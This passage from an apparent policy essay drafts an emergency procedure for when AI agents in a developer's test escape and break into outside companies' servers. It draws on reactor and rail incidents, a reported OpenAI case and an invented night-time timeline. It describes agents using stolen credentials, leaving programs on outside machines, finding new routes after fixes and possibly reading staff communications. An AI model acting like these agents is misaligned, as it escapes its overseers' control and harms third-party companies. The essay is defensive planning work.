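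The message separates logs from guesses because officials at Three Mile Island acted on a radiation reading without knowing where the helicopter had taken it. The liaison speaks directly to the affected company because the fire chief at East Palestine heard about his tank cars mainly from the railway and its contractors. The procedure includes a request to keep logs because OpenAI notified Australia so late. Those logs are also useful because, as TechRadar points out, the affected company's own systems created them, so the agent's own account need not be the only evidence.

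The call to the government comes early, before the legal reporting deadlines, because officials may know another way to reach the company. A federal rule that will probably take effect in early 2027 will give companies in critical sectors 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

Each wait in the procedure ends when conditions that someone can check are met, because the evacuation of Okuma became a hold point with no time limit. Restarting requires changing whatever led the agents out, because OpenAI fixed one route on 7 July and the agents found another the next day.

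### A night when the company does not answer

In this invented example, an agent gets into a server belonging to a small data company early on a Saturday morning. Times are in UTC.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | The agent logs in with a credential it found online. The software suspends all 300 agents in the test. |
| 02:02 | The engineer on shift disconnects the test and reaches the duty officer. |
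| 02:20 | The logs identify the company and show that the agent left a program running on its server. The 30 minutes for step 7 begin. |
| 02:30 | The liaison calls the company's security number and gets voicemail. She leaves the message and emails the form. |
| 02:40 | She tries the company's main number. Nobody answers. |
| 02:50 | The deadline passes, so she calls the hosting company. |
| 03:05 | The host's night staff call back on the developer's published number and repeat the message. Using powers in their own contract, they cut the server's internet connection and leave its disk alone. |
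| 03:20 | The liaison reaches the government contact, who looks for another number for the company. |
| 03:50 | Staff finish the copies, and a second person opens them. |
| 05:30 | Staff finish revoking the developer's credentials. |
| 08:10 | An employee of the data company hears the voicemail, calls back and repeats the message. She cancels the stolen credential. |
| 08:30 | The developer offers to remove the program. The company refuses because it wants to copy the program first. |
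| Tuesday | The new controls pass the replay, but the agents' tasks are still impossible to complete honestly. The head of safety refuses to restart the test. |

Without the no-reply rule, the program could have kept its connection until at least 08:10, about five hours longer, while the liaison did her job by calling a number that nobody answered.

The 30-minute figure is a guess. A writer with real data would use the calculation for the latest safe start, working backwards from when damage is likely to occur. If agents spread as fast as those in July, there would be no time to wait for the office to open.

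The example works because the host answered and had the power to help. If the host had been silent too, the developer would have had to stay out of the server while the program went on running. This is the hardest choice in the draft, because going in could stop the harm. But it could also destroy evidence or crash a service that people depend on, and the law may treat it as a second break-in. Hosting companies and large customers could help by agreeing beforehand to a few emergency commands, much as American authorities pre-authorise dispersants, but the developer can't have such an agreement with a company it has never heard of.

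### Can industrial practice carry over?

Reactor procedures are based on physics. Babcock & Wilcox could calculate roughly when the water at Davis-Besse would stop covering the core, but there is no similar calculation for what an AI agent will try next. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) describes AI incidents as hard to reproduce and their root causes as hard to find.

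The early steps don't need that knowledge. Suspending a program stops it, whatever it was trying to achieve, provided the developer has suspended every copy. The later steps depend on it much more. A replay tests whether the controls would catch the same incident again, but an agent may do something else next time. Staff may also be wrong about what led the agents out. The objection therefore holds for the restart conditions, which are the best available checks but much weaker than a reactor calculation. If staff can't find a cause, the test stays stopped under the draft, but a developer under commercial pressure may not accept that for long.

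Agents can act in seconds, while the duty officer has five minutes to pick up the telephone, so Step 1 is automatic, like a reactor's first response. Gruetzemacher adds that a circuit breaker should disconnect by default if it fails. The procedure applies that idea to the test by treating a silent monitor as a trigger.

Automatic suspension starts only after the event that triggers it, when the agent has already sent the money or filed the false police tip. The developer has to block such actions beforehand, because no emergency procedure can undo them.

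The cost of false alarms depends on which step they trigger. Suspending a test is worthwhile on average when

chance that the alarm is real × harm that the pause prevents > cost of the pause

If a pause wastes $50,000 of computing and an intrusion would cost other people $5 million, pausing is worth it when more than one alarm in a hundred is real. When the NRC compared the two errors for feed-and-bleed cooling, it also found that hesitating was worse than acting unnecessarily.

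These figures are invented, and they don't account for staff who may be tempted to silence a frequent alarm by adding addresses to the approved list. A developer should count its false alarms and correct the list openly. Pausing a model in public use also harms its users, which the developer should include in its estimate. Saul (2026), who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises companies to work out in advance what they can isolate without breaking live services, and what they would lose by doing nothing.

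A false alarm to an outsider is worse than one inside the company, because the outsider may shut down a healthy service. Step 7 therefore has a stricter trigger than step 1. An attempted connection stops the test, but the liaison calls the outsider only when the records show that an agent got in or submitted something.

Agents that can read a developer's passwords and keys, as those in July did, might also read staff email or chat, so the liaison needs a telephone that does not depend on the developer's network and a printed list of numbers. The email in the example contains no passwords, but an agent that read it could still learn that someone had noticed. Suspending the agents first reduces this risk but does not remove it, because a program on an outside machine may also be monitoring communications.

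The person who answers the phone at 2:30 am has to decide whether to trust a stranger who asks her to cancel credentials. Fraudsters make similar calls, and AI can imitate voices. Calling back on a published number is a reasonable check if somebody answers. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to set up channels for reports from affected third parties. Developers could use the same number for those reports and for callbacks.

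Early notice also creates legal risk, because a developer that calls within 30 minutes will sometimes say things that turn out to be wrong. According to Legal 500's *The Cyber Crossfire* (2026), initial statements and early decisions about preserving evidence can shape later investigations, and the US Congress generally maintains that common-law privileges do not limit what it can obtain.

The form reduces this risk by keeping guesses apart from logged facts. The EU's code of practice also helps, because reporting a serious incident under it is not an admission of wrongdoing (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). But that principle covers reports to the authorities, and it may not protect a developer from a claim by the company it has just called. Calling early can therefore cost the developer money, but that is a poor reason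 to wait. The other company would bear the harm in the meantime, and waiting also creates legal risk, as OpenAI found in Australia.

### An exercise that the text could fail

AI companies already hold some exercises. *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), an Axios report carried by Ya Libnan, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". Anthropic declined to comment. Discussing a scenario does not test whether someone outside the company will believe an emergency call from a person they don't know.

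A proper test of this draft would involve the developer, a company playing the victim, a hosting company and a government contact. It would take place at night, and participants would know the week but not the hour. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests basing exercises on the accident scenarios from developers' hazard analyses and including computing and network providers. SANS asks companies whether their plans cover a breach caused by a supplier's internal test, including whom to call. It also asks whether they have practised for two serious incidents in one week, an exercise that would show whether the developer has only one person who can act as liaison.

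The organisers should write down beforehand what would count as failure. The text fails if:

- two people with the same readings choose different steps
- the liaison waits for permission to call
- the company hears the message but can't say which credentials to cancel
- anyone enters the company's server without its agreement
- anyone erases a file before a second person has opened the copy
- the deputy and the duty officer both give orders, or neither does.

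An exercise can fail because of the wording, the equipment or the training, so the organisers should run it again with a different crew and check that the telephones and the suspend command work. If both crews misread the same line, the writer should change that line. If one crew reads it correctly but can't open the copies, the developer needs better equipment or training, and rewriting the step would hide the problem.

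The organisers should also include a request that the writer did not expect. For example, the company's lawyer might demand that the developer delete the stolen customer data immediately. Step 10 forbids erasing anything until the company has said what it needs, which the lawyer has now done. One person could read the demand as permission to delete the data, while another could keep it because a second victim may need it. The draft would fail because it supports both readings.

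A better version would add this line to step 10: "IF the company asks the developer to delete its data, THEN give a sealed copy to an independent investigator the company accepts, and delete the developer's copy after the investigator has opened the sealed one." If the company does not accept any investigator, the developer would keep the data sealed and ask a court to decide.
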